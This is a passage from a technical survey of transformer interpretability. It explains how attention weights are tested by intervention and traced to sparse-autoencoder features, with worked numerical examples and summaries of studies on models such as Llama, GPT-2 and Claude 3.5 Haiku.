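Bibal and colleagues describe a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention weights are not Shapley values, which are a standard way of dividing credit for a result among the inputs. Attention flow, the method that treats weights as pipe capacities, does produce Shapley values. It therefore divides the flow through the network fairly, but this is useful only if the flow represents what the model used.

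Whether attention weights count as an explanation may also depend on the type of attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tested whether hidden states with larger weights contained more information about the model's output. Additive attention did better on this test than scaled dot-product attention. However, the paper used classifiers with one attention layer, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

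According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support. More recent work tests transformers by changing their attention while they run. For example, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) does this with GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2.

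## What happens when attention is tested by intervention

An experimenter can intervene in a running transformer by removing a token, blocking attention from one position to another, removing a head, or shifting attention towards chosen tokens. The results can differ widely even for the same model and text, because each intervention tests something different.

### Four interventions

In the earlier example, a head gave three positions weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its output was (0.157, 0.490), mostly from position 2. If we block the link to position 2 by setting its score to minus infinity before softmax, the other two weights grow to 0.881 and 0.119, and the output becomes (0.207, 0). Removing the whole head makes the output (0, 0). Adding 2 to position 2's original score instead raises its weight to 0.705 and changes the output to (0.061, 1.411).

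The effect of removing the token can't be calculated from this head alone. Every head in every layer loses access to the token, so hidden states can change at all later positions.

| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove a token | Whether the output depends on the token by any route |
| Block one link | Whether the output depends on what one position reads directly from another |
| Remove a head | Whether the model needs that head, whatever it reads |
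| Shift weight towards a token | Whether more attention to the token would change the output |

Blocking a link leaves indirect routes open. *CASE* (2026) considers a model that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then answers. It proves that if we block attention from the answer to the instruction in every head of every layer, the answer depends on the instruction only through the hidden states of the written reasoning. But the instruction has already shaped those states, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show that the model ignored the instruction.

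### Learning which heads to rely on

Testing every token by removal is slow because each test requires another run of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict the results from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head.

Let s be a token or sentence in the input. For each head h, AT2 adds up the weights that a response token gives to the tokens in s, and averages this total over the response. Call the result A_h(s). The predicted influence of s is

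score(s) = θ_1 A_1(s) + θ_2 A_2(s) + … + θ_H A_H(s)

where H is the number of heads in the whole model and the θ's are the learned coefficients.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives sentence 1 a total weight of 0.6 and sentence 2 a weight of 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. If we average the two heads equally, the sentences score 0.35 and 0.40, so sentence 2 looks more influential. If we instead multiply the first head's weights by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1 before adding them, the scores are 0.55 and 0.16, and sentence 1 looks much more influential.

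To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each. In each ablation, they hid each input token with probability one half, by masking it in all layers and heads, and measured the probability p of the original response. The sum of the remaining tokens' scores serves as a prediction of that result, and training adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as well as possible with log(p / (1 − p)). The ablations take about 64,000 runs of the model, but they only have to be done once. AT2 can then score a new response without any ablations.

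They evaluated AT2 with two metrics. The top-k drop measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed:

top-k drop = log p(response | full input) − log p(response | input without the top k)

They used k = 5. If removing the sources reduces the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by about 2.3. The second metric, the linear datamodeling score, also tests the scores outside the top five. They removed random sets of sources many times, predicted each result by adding up the scores of the sources left in, and calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the ablations correctly.

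In tests on summarisation and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, AT2 consistently outperformed gradients and a plain average over heads on both metrics. It roughly matched a method that fits a new linear model to each response, which needs at least 32 extra runs per response. AT2 took less than half as long as one run. The plain average did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers. In Llama they were spread more evenly, which may be why averaging does less harm in some models.

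AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from general instructions as with those learned from the task itself. This suggests that some heads are reliably informative across many kinds of text. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

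However, a large coefficient shows only that a head's weights help to predict which tokens matter, not that the head carries the information, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated tokens rather than heads. Another head might attend to the same tokens and carry the information instead.

They also point out that the formula treats each source separately, so it misses interactions between sources. Attention contributes to the probabilities of all candidate tokens, not only the one the model chooses. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both.

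### When removing a sentence changes nothing

AT2's training and both of its metrics treat the effect of removing text as the true measure of that text's influence. This can mislead when the same evidence appears twice. If either of two sentences is enough for the right answer, removing only one has no effect, so testing them one at a time gives both a score of zero.

Random ablations handle this case better. Suppose we remove each sentence half the time. When the first sentence is present, the model always has the evidence, and when the first sentence is absent, the model has the evidence half the time. The first sentence therefore gets a score of 0.5, and so does the second.

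*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in classifiers built from language models, which choose among given answers without writing text. Like AT2, its method learns a coefficient for each head's attention, but it learns it from the effects of removing one passage at a time. The method also uses attention from positions just before the last one, and this addition accounted for most of its improvement over AT2.

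They compared the results with evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions. In 20 of 24 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the passage ranked highest by the attention-based method was marked as evidence more often than the passage whose removal had the largest effect, even though the method was trained on measurements of those effects. The two approaches did about equally well when removing a single passage could change the prediction a lot. The attention-based method did better in other cases, including those with duplicate evidence.

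Cheng and colleagues set out to find passages relevant to the question, and this tests whether the passages are relevant, not why the model gave its answer. The method often found the right evidence even when the classifier answered wrongly, so a highlighted passage can't be taken as the reason for the answer.

Removing a passage may also have little effect because the model already learned its content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared how four methods ranked passages before and after the model was trained on related material. All four rely mainly on changing the input and measuring the response. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The paper calls the resulting scores unfaithful, but a low score correctly indicates that the model didn't need the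 passage. It would mislead someone who wants to know whether the passage supports the answer.

### Attention between reasoning steps

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and attention might show which steps the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using reading-comprehension and opinion questions. AT2 again beat the plain average and gradients, and roughly matched methods that need many ablations for each response.

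Only a few heads seem to be useful for this. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) had three other language models label reasoning steps as essential or redundant, and kept the labels all three agreed on. They measured how often each head gave more attention per token to an essential step than to a redundant one while the model wrote its final solution. The best head did so 95% of the time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Most heads were at or below the 50% expected by chance.

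The labels came from models judging the text, so this result alone shows only plausibility. Nie and colleagues got better evidence from a removal test on hard competition problems, in which they deleted 30% of the steps and asked for a final solution. The number of problems solved within 32 attempts fell when they deleted the steps that the best head attended to most, but changed little when they deleted the steps it attended to least.

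They also used the heads in training to discourage redundant steps. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and its average response shrank from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. Most of this change came from a general length penalty, which by itself gave 62.2% accuracy and 4,046 tokens. Adding the attention signal shortened responses by a further 23% or so, at almost the same accuracy.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared three measures of a sentence's importance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They studied 20 responses, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten mathematics problems.

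The first measure uses attention alone. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate the attention of later sentences on a few earlier ones. Planning sentences, expressions of doubt and checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

The second measure, resampling, doesn't intervene on attention. The model continues its response 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, Bogdan and colleagues kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of different meaning, and compared their final answers with those from the second set. For example, one problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading toward 20, because it counted four binary digits for each of the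 five 6s, which wrongly includes a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it began converting the number to decimal, and from there it was much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. Forcing an immediate answer at that point wouldn't have revealed this effect, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

The third measure is how the model's predictions in later sentences change when all attention to one sentence is blocked in every layer and head.

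| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

These correlations are weak, though resampling is noisy and the measures aren't meant to be identical. Resampling includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences, while blocking aims to isolate direct effects. Bogdan and colleagues also note that a sentence's place in the response affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that didn't occur in training. Receiver-head attention is a reasonable way to choose which sentences to test by intervention, but not a substitute for testing them.

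A model may also attend to its reasoning regardless of the reasoning's content. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares attention to the real reasoning with attention to the same sentences in random order. The difference was at most 6 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, 7 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 7 to 19 in DeepSeek-R1. The larger models evidently responded to the content, but Qwen3-8B did so even where the paper judges the reasoning "ultimately decorative", meaning that the answer didn't depend on it.

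In a study of agents that search for information over many turns, low attention was a fairly good guide to which old search results could be hidden. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that results from the latest past turn received about 10% of the attention, those from the turn before 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Hiding old results often left accuracy unchanged. But the percentages are averages over layers, and a single result can matter more than the average suggests. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which scores reasoning steps by the attention they get from the final answer, also warns that scores for individual responses vary with the length and structure of the reasoning.

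### Giving function words more attention

If attention weights determine how much a token contributes, increasing them should change what the model predicts. Dangal and Shakya tested this on function words in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that these words help models carry context across a sentence, so they added a constant δ to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers.

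With δ = 2, average attention at function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. These increases are surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. Function words that held 20% of a head's attention would then hold 65%. The intervention may therefore have been weaker than the size of δ suggests.

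The effects on their measure of how performance degrades with distance were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None that was significant |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | None that was significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |

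The gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out. The harm in the larger Llama model was greatest with δ = 0.1, which multiplies relative weights by only 1.1. Chance is a likely explanation because there were only two runs, and Dangal and Shakya call this result preliminary.

They conclude that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries worked better than inserting random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the random words lowered it by 0.029. A new comma adds a hidden state that can hold information from the text before it, whereas an attention bonus only increases how much the model uses existing positions. But the random words also went into random places, so the commas' placement could explain the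 smaller drop.

A second argument in the paper doesn't work. Average attention falls faster with distance in Llama 3.2 1B than in OPT-1.3B, and Llama was also worse at retrieving a fact from 80 tokens back (58.5% against 84.0%). This is what one would expect if less attention meant worse retrieval, but Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite of what the attention curves predict. Their data contain better support for the claim, because both models retrieved facts more accurately at longer distances, where average attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

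The experiment has other limits. The largest model has about 3 billion parameters. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also gave the bonus to every head. If only a few heads use function words, the bonus might help those heads and disturb others.

This result is compatible with AT2's success, because a head's weights can show which tokens matter even if increasing them further wouldn't help. The experiment is evidence against average attention being a bottleneck on performance, but it doesn't show that particular heads can attend elsewhere without consequences.

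### Heads that compensate

When one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer may start attending to it. Kamath and colleagues suspected this "hydra head" effect when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing the second "Aunt" with "Sally". To do this, they had to steer what roughly 3–10% of the model's heads read at "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough. This is good evidence of compensation in that example, though they left a detailed study for later.

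Suppose head A adds 2 to the model's score for the right answer. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 1.8 when A is blocked. Blocking A then lowers the score by only 0.2, so A looks almost irrelevant. If we freeze B's contribution at zero, blocking A lowers the score by the full 2. Freezing only B's attention pattern might not achieve this, because B could still read changed hidden states from the positions it attends to.

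Compensation differs from ordinary redundancy, in which two heads are active all along and either is enough. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments that remove heads, that backup heads which become active only after a removal can make a model look redundant when, in normal use, it isn't. Some heads suppress others, so removing a suppressing head can improve performance.

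For these reasons, finding no effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Suppose that removing an important head has no visible effect 60% of the time, and removing an unimportant one has none 95% of the time. If we start out thinking that a head is as likely to be important as not, seeing no effect lowers the probability only from 50% to 39%. Seeing an effect raises it to 89%. (These rates are invented, and the true ones will depend on the model and the task.)

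A visible effect from removing a head isn't conclusive either. Kadem and Zheng warn that the removal can produce hidden states unlike any that occur in normal use, and later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to what the head does.

Removing heads in groups reduces the risk of missing an important one. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead removes sets of heads and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which heads remain. The linear model's coefficients measure the effect of the heads themselves, unlike AT2's. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one at a time shows no effect for either. When we remove each of them half the time, both get a coefficient of 0.5, as the duplicate sentences did.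 The linear model still can't distinguish two interchangeable heads from two heads that each contribute half the effect. We can tell these cases apart by comparing removing each head alone with removing both.

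## Tracing an attention score to features

Interventions can show that a model needs a head to attend to a certain token, but not why the head attends there. One way to find out is to identify which features of the hidden states at the two positions made the attention score high.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

An attention score is linear in each of the two hidden states, so if we write both as sums of features, we can multiply out the score and get one term for each pair of features.

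The usual tool for finding the features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount that goes into the sum. The rebuilt state also includes a constant vector b, the bias, and differs from the original by an error e:

h_i = x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 + … + b + e_i

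h_j = y_1 f_1 + y_2 f_2 + … + b + e_j

The x's are the activations at the query position and the y's those at the key position. Features m and n then add x_m y_n g_mn to the score, where

g_mn = f_m W_QK f_nᵀ / √d_k

is the strength of the pair. Terms that involve a bias or an error make up the rest, and the total is exactly the score. (If the model normalises hidden states first, one treats the scaling factor as fixed for the text.) As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, the pair strengths depend only on the model's weights, while the activations depend on the text.

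Suppose each position has two active features, with no bias or error. The pair strengths are 2 for the first features, 1 for the second features and 0 for the mixed pairs:

| | Key feature 1 (activation 1.5) | Key feature 2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The first pair contributes 6 of the total score of 7. Removing either its query feature or its key feature removes all 6, so that contribution belongs to the pair as a whole.

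The attention weight can't be split in this way. If the only other key has a score of 5, this key gets a weight of 0.881. Without the first pair the weight would be 0.018, a drop of 0.863, and without the second it would be 0.731, a drop of 0.150. The two drops add up to 1.013, which is more than the whole weight.

### Which heads carry a link

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025 to fill a gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an attribution graph as a map of the steps a model takes on one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, and the links show how much one feature contributes to another. To make the contributions add up, *Circuit Tracing* freezes the attention patterns at their observed values. This is still common practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same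 and notes that its graphs therefore leave out the effect of features on attention patterns.

A link between two positions may also combine the work of many heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore record a "head loading" for each head, which is its share of the link. If the source feature f_s has activation x_s at position s, and the target feature f_t has activation x_t at position t, a head's loading is

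x_s x_t a_ts (f_s W_OV f_tᵀ)

where a_ts is the head's attention weight from t to s. A head with a weight of 0.9 might turn the source feature into the target feature with a strength of only 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8. With both activations at 1, the loadings are 0.09 and 0.24, so the head with the smaller weight carries more of the link.

This calculation is only practical if each link spans a single layer. With 16 heads per layer, information that crosses three layers can pass through one head or none in each, which gives 17³ = 4,913 routes. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of every layer, so that each link runs from one layer to the next. The drawback is that links through feed-forward networks are no longer linear and may describe only the current prompt.

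### Why the model attends to "Sally"

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the second "Aunt" with "Sally", some heads attend back to the first "Sally". The earlier graph already showed this, and an attention pattern would add little to it.

The feature pairs suggest that these heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had to steer many heads at once, probably because other heads compensate. The steering didn't change the information that the heads copy from "Sally", so it affected the answer by changing where the heads attended.

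An earlier head must have moved the information that Sally is an aunt to the "Sally" position. Kamath and colleagues found a set of heads that attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and write a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". On a heat map, these would look like heads that always attend to the previous token, but their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at the query position and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key position.

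A variant of the prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The score rose because "Mary" features matched features for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" features matched each other. Mixed pairs of these features contributed little, as in the invented example. The query-side bias also matched general name features, so these heads tend somewhat to attend to names regardless of what the query position contains.

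Similar heads can match on properties other than repeated words. Luger and colleagues examined a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied the line break, whereas an ordinary induction head would have needed an earlier "gleam" to do so.

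### Choosing an answer from a list

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. Its attention pattern would show that certain heads attend to option B, but not whether they do so because it is the right answer or because it is the middle option.

Luger and colleagues later described a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which matches a key feature for a correct answer. The query-side bias also matched the "correct answer" feature, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even when there is no multiple-choice question.

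In the steering test, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, and in some runs also raised them on option A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirming the mechanism. They learned less about how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features drew on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question, but error terms prevented them from tracing the rest of the path.

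There is good reason to doubt that models generally answer multiple-choice questions this way. If the options come before the question, a causal mask prevents the hidden states at the options from using the question, so they usually can't mark the right one. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* tested both orders on Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model answered 98.6% of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The heads that contributed most directly to the right answer were nearly the same in both orders. The same held for two smaller models on simpler tasks.

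This shows that those Llama models have some other way to find the answer. It doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model and was always given the question first. The same heads could match on different features in the two formats, and we couldn't tell from a list of heads. Luger and colleagues found that the head they studied matches on entirely different features in other kinds of text.

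### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In both versions, the links that mattered came from the "banana" position, and the features there didn't explain why one version led to "yes" and the other to "no". The versions differed in which heads carried the links. One set, called concordance heads, carried them in the yellow version, and another set, called discordance heads, did so in the red version. The pair of banana and yellow features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. The pair of banana and red features had the opposite effect.

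The two sets of heads also turn what they read at "banana" into different features. Concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties of things, and discordance heads write one for clashing statements. In either version, an attention pattern would show a head attending from the colour to "banana", but not whether the head had found a match or a clash.

For the steering test, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow version and, only in the queries of these heads, raised one "red" feature and lowered one "yellow" feature. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". In further tests, scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to reverse the answer. Turning a "no" into a "yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a "yes" into a "no" through the discordance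 heads. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear clash is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check sums. A feature at "23" for numbers that go up in steps of five matched the "5" in 18 + 5 = 23 but clashed with the "6" in 18 + 6 = 23. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had first computed the correct sum.

Some of this is visible in the weights without any features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. (This doesn't conflict with O'Desky's equal counts, which apply to the symmetric part of the matrix and not to the matrix itself.)

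### Opposites, and a model with fewer links

Kamath and colleagues also gave the model a French sentence to complete with the opposite of "petit" (small), and it produced "grand" (large). A few heads carried most of the link from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features in those heads' queries made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. An attention pattern would have shown attention to "petit", but not whether the model was computing its opposite or a synonym.

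Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied the English version in GPT-2, where more than forty heads together carried 80% of the link from "large" to "small". That was too many heads to explain one by one, so they gave every query-key pair a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Only 0.22% of the gates stayed open on average, while the prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

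In the retrained model, five heads carried 80% of the link, each through one query-key pair. Features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most, while features for bracketed words influenced the queries most. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the findings on Claude. This account is cleaner, but it describes a different model, and the original GPT-2 may spread the computation over forty heads for reasons that the retraining removed.

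### Finding matches without a feature dictionary

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method that works directly with queries and keys, without needing a sparse autoencoder. The researcher picks a property in advance and collects two sets of query-key pairs, one where the query and key agree on the property and one where they disagree. Everything else should be the same in both sets.

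For each pair, one multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a d_k × d_k table. Averaging these tables over each set and subtracting gives the contrastive covariance:

ΔC = (average of qᵀk when they agree) − (average of qᵀk when they disagree)

Suppose d_k is 2, and the first entry of each vector stores the property as +1 or −1. The second entries store something unrelated to the property, and their product averages 0.3 in both sets. The two averages and their difference are then

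[[1, 0], [0, 0.3]] − [[−1, 0], [0, 0.3]] = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The 0.3 cancels, and the remainder shows that the head compares this property in the first entries of the query and key. In a real head, the property could lie along any directions. We can find them with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of matched directions ordered by size. The estimated rank, or how many independent directions the head uses for the property, is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

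Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads for which they knew the right answer. Each head received 16 items, each with two hidden properties and a label, and had to return the label of the item whose properties matched a given query. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered their ranks. When they then swapped the parts of the keys that stored the two properties between the right item and a wrong one, all the attention moved to the wrong item. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention.

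When the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, it stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. Nobody knows how often this happens in large models.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of the five categories they tried (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) needed just one direction. Swapping keys along those five directions moved only part of the attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, so the heads also match on something else.

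Their second case is about keeping track of what belongs together. The prompt lists nine objects and the box each is in, then asks for the box that contains, for example, the jam. A head could find the box by order, if the jam was the second object and it attends to the second box, or by the identity of the object. An attention pattern shows the same thing in both cases, which is attention to the right box. Lee and colleagues found both kinds of match in the same heads:

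| What the head matches | Usual rank | Effect of swapping it between two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the list | 2 or 3 | Some attention moves |
| Identity of the object | 9 or 10 | Some attention moves |
| Both | – | Most attention moves |

The method also divides a score into parts by splitting the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, then taking the dot product of each with the key. In one example, the order and identity parts leave some of the score unexplained. The order part also favoured a wrong box, which would be hard to notice in the weights after softmax.

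A feature dictionary can reveal matches nobody thought to look for, such as the rhyme in the poem. Contrastive covariances find only properties that the researcher has defined, but they avoid the work of building a dictionary and the errors it introduces, and they can treat a property that needs ten directions as a single unit. On real text, it is also hard to vary only the chosen property, since fruits, for example, differ from vehicles in many ways besides the name of their category.

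Different choices of W_Q and W_K can give the same W_QK. Feature-pair terms use only W_QK, so they are the same for all such choices. The method based on ΔC can give different results, because re-expressing the queries and keys can change the singular values of ΔC, though not its exact rank. This can change the estimated rank and how the method divides a score into parts.

### A large term may not explain the choice

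A pair of features can add a lot to a score without affecting where the head attends. In the invented example, suppose the competing key has only the first feature, also with an activation of 1.5. Its score is 6, against 7 for the original key. Both keys' scores include the same term of 6, so that term has no effect on their weights. The original key gets 73% of the attention only because of its additional term of 1.

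Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method gives the terms for every key, including negative terms, but a person has to look through them to find out why the head didn't attend elsewhere.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, show how much competition for attention can affect a feature. One feature in the output of a GPT-2 head becomes active at "com" when "://" came earlier, as at the end of a web address. But if "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. They call such a competitor a distractor. Among texts that contained the right pair for a feature, between 5% and 25% also contained a distractor, and the feature was less active in those texts on average. Each copy of a distractor they added to the beginning of a text reduced the feature's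 activation further. Someone who looked only at texts in which the feature was active would probably miss this effect.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with competition by ranking causes by their effect on the attention weight. Its method, ACC++, splits a hidden state into contributions from each earlier component, then splits each contribution along the singular directions of W_QK. It estimates how much each resulting piece affects the weight and removes those with the largest effects until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece that raises all scores equally would rank at the bottom.

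The resulting explanations are much smaller than those from the group's earlier method, which used a linear stand-in for the weight. On a task where Gemma 2 2B must identify who received something, the number of links fell from about 7,100 to 215. ACC++ also defines the pieces more narrowly, so the treatment of competition may account for only part of this reduction. Some pieces are hard to understand. In an automated test, 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 had a meaningful description, compared with only 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models tested.

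### Position and error terms

With rotary encoding, the strength of a feature pair depends on the distance between the two positions. A pair might have a strength of 2 at a distance of one token and 0.5 at fifty, which would make its term in the invented example 6 or 1.5. A list of feature pairs would not show this difference, because the two labels are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues leave position out, although they expect it to matter for induction. Distance matters, for instance, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, because a head at "Bob" should attend to the nearer title. Franco and colleagues get the right score at every distance by rotating the hidden states before splitting them, which lets them use one W_QK for each head.

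Error terms are a more basic problem, because no one can interpret them. All the terms together sum to the score even when much of it comes from terms involving the error vectors, so a short list of sensible feature pairs may account for only part of the score. Readers need to know what share of the score such a list covers in order to judge it.

### The same score in different features

The split also depends on which features one starts with. Suppose the two features in the invented example are at right angles and have length 1. We could describe the same hidden states with two other directions, one halfway between the original features and one at right angles to it. The query activations become 2.12 and 0.71 and the key activations 1.77 and 0.35. The pair strengths become 1.5 for the matching pairs and 0.5 for the mixed ones. The score is still 7, but its terms are now

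5.625 + 0.375 + 0.625 + 0.375

instead of 6 + 1. Both splits are exact. Algebra can't tell us which is the better explanation, so the case for one set of features has to come from elsewhere, for instance from steering.

Singular directions are mathematically guaranteed to produce no mixed terms. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses them to describe a head as a set of separate channels, each of which matches one query direction with one key direction. In the "Mary Sue" example, the absence of mixed terms was instead a finding, because Kamath and colleagues had chosen their features without reference to the head.

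Friedman and colleagues also doubt that features from a standard sparse autoencoder are the best units for explaining attention, because the autoencoder is trained to rebuild hidden states, not to make a head's behaviour simple. They suggest training the features together with the rules that use them. With existing features, simple rules that pair one query feature with one key feature predicted the outputs of early heads in GPT-2 fairly well and those of later heads less well.

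Even feature pairs that make sense may not predict what a head will do on a new text. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". In the examples they examined, a feature for the token "1" matched a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

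## Whether a single head is the right thing to interpret

The head that joins the two tokens of a year also does two other things unrelated to dates. If many heads are like this, what a head does on one task may be a poor predictor of what it does on others.

A head may also not be a natural unit because its function is spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. Or a head may have a single function that depends on so many directions of the hidden states that no short description predicts its behaviour.

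### Induction heads, the easy case

People can often read an induction head's attention pattern directly, as in the "Barack Obama" example. Luger and colleagues looked for these heads by averaging each head's attention weight over all pairs of positions where attending would copy a literal repetition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found induction heads at every depth. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. The average measures the looser heads poorly because it counts only exact repetitions.

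The head that matches rhymes is one of these. Others match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The rhyme head is fairly easy to describe because only its matching is unusual. It finds an earlier ending that sounds similar and copies what came next.

### A head with three jobs

Anthropic's researchers first knew the year head as one that measures the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it attends

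- from a line break to the previous line break, which helps it to compute the line's width
- from the second part of a split word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret"
- from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them.

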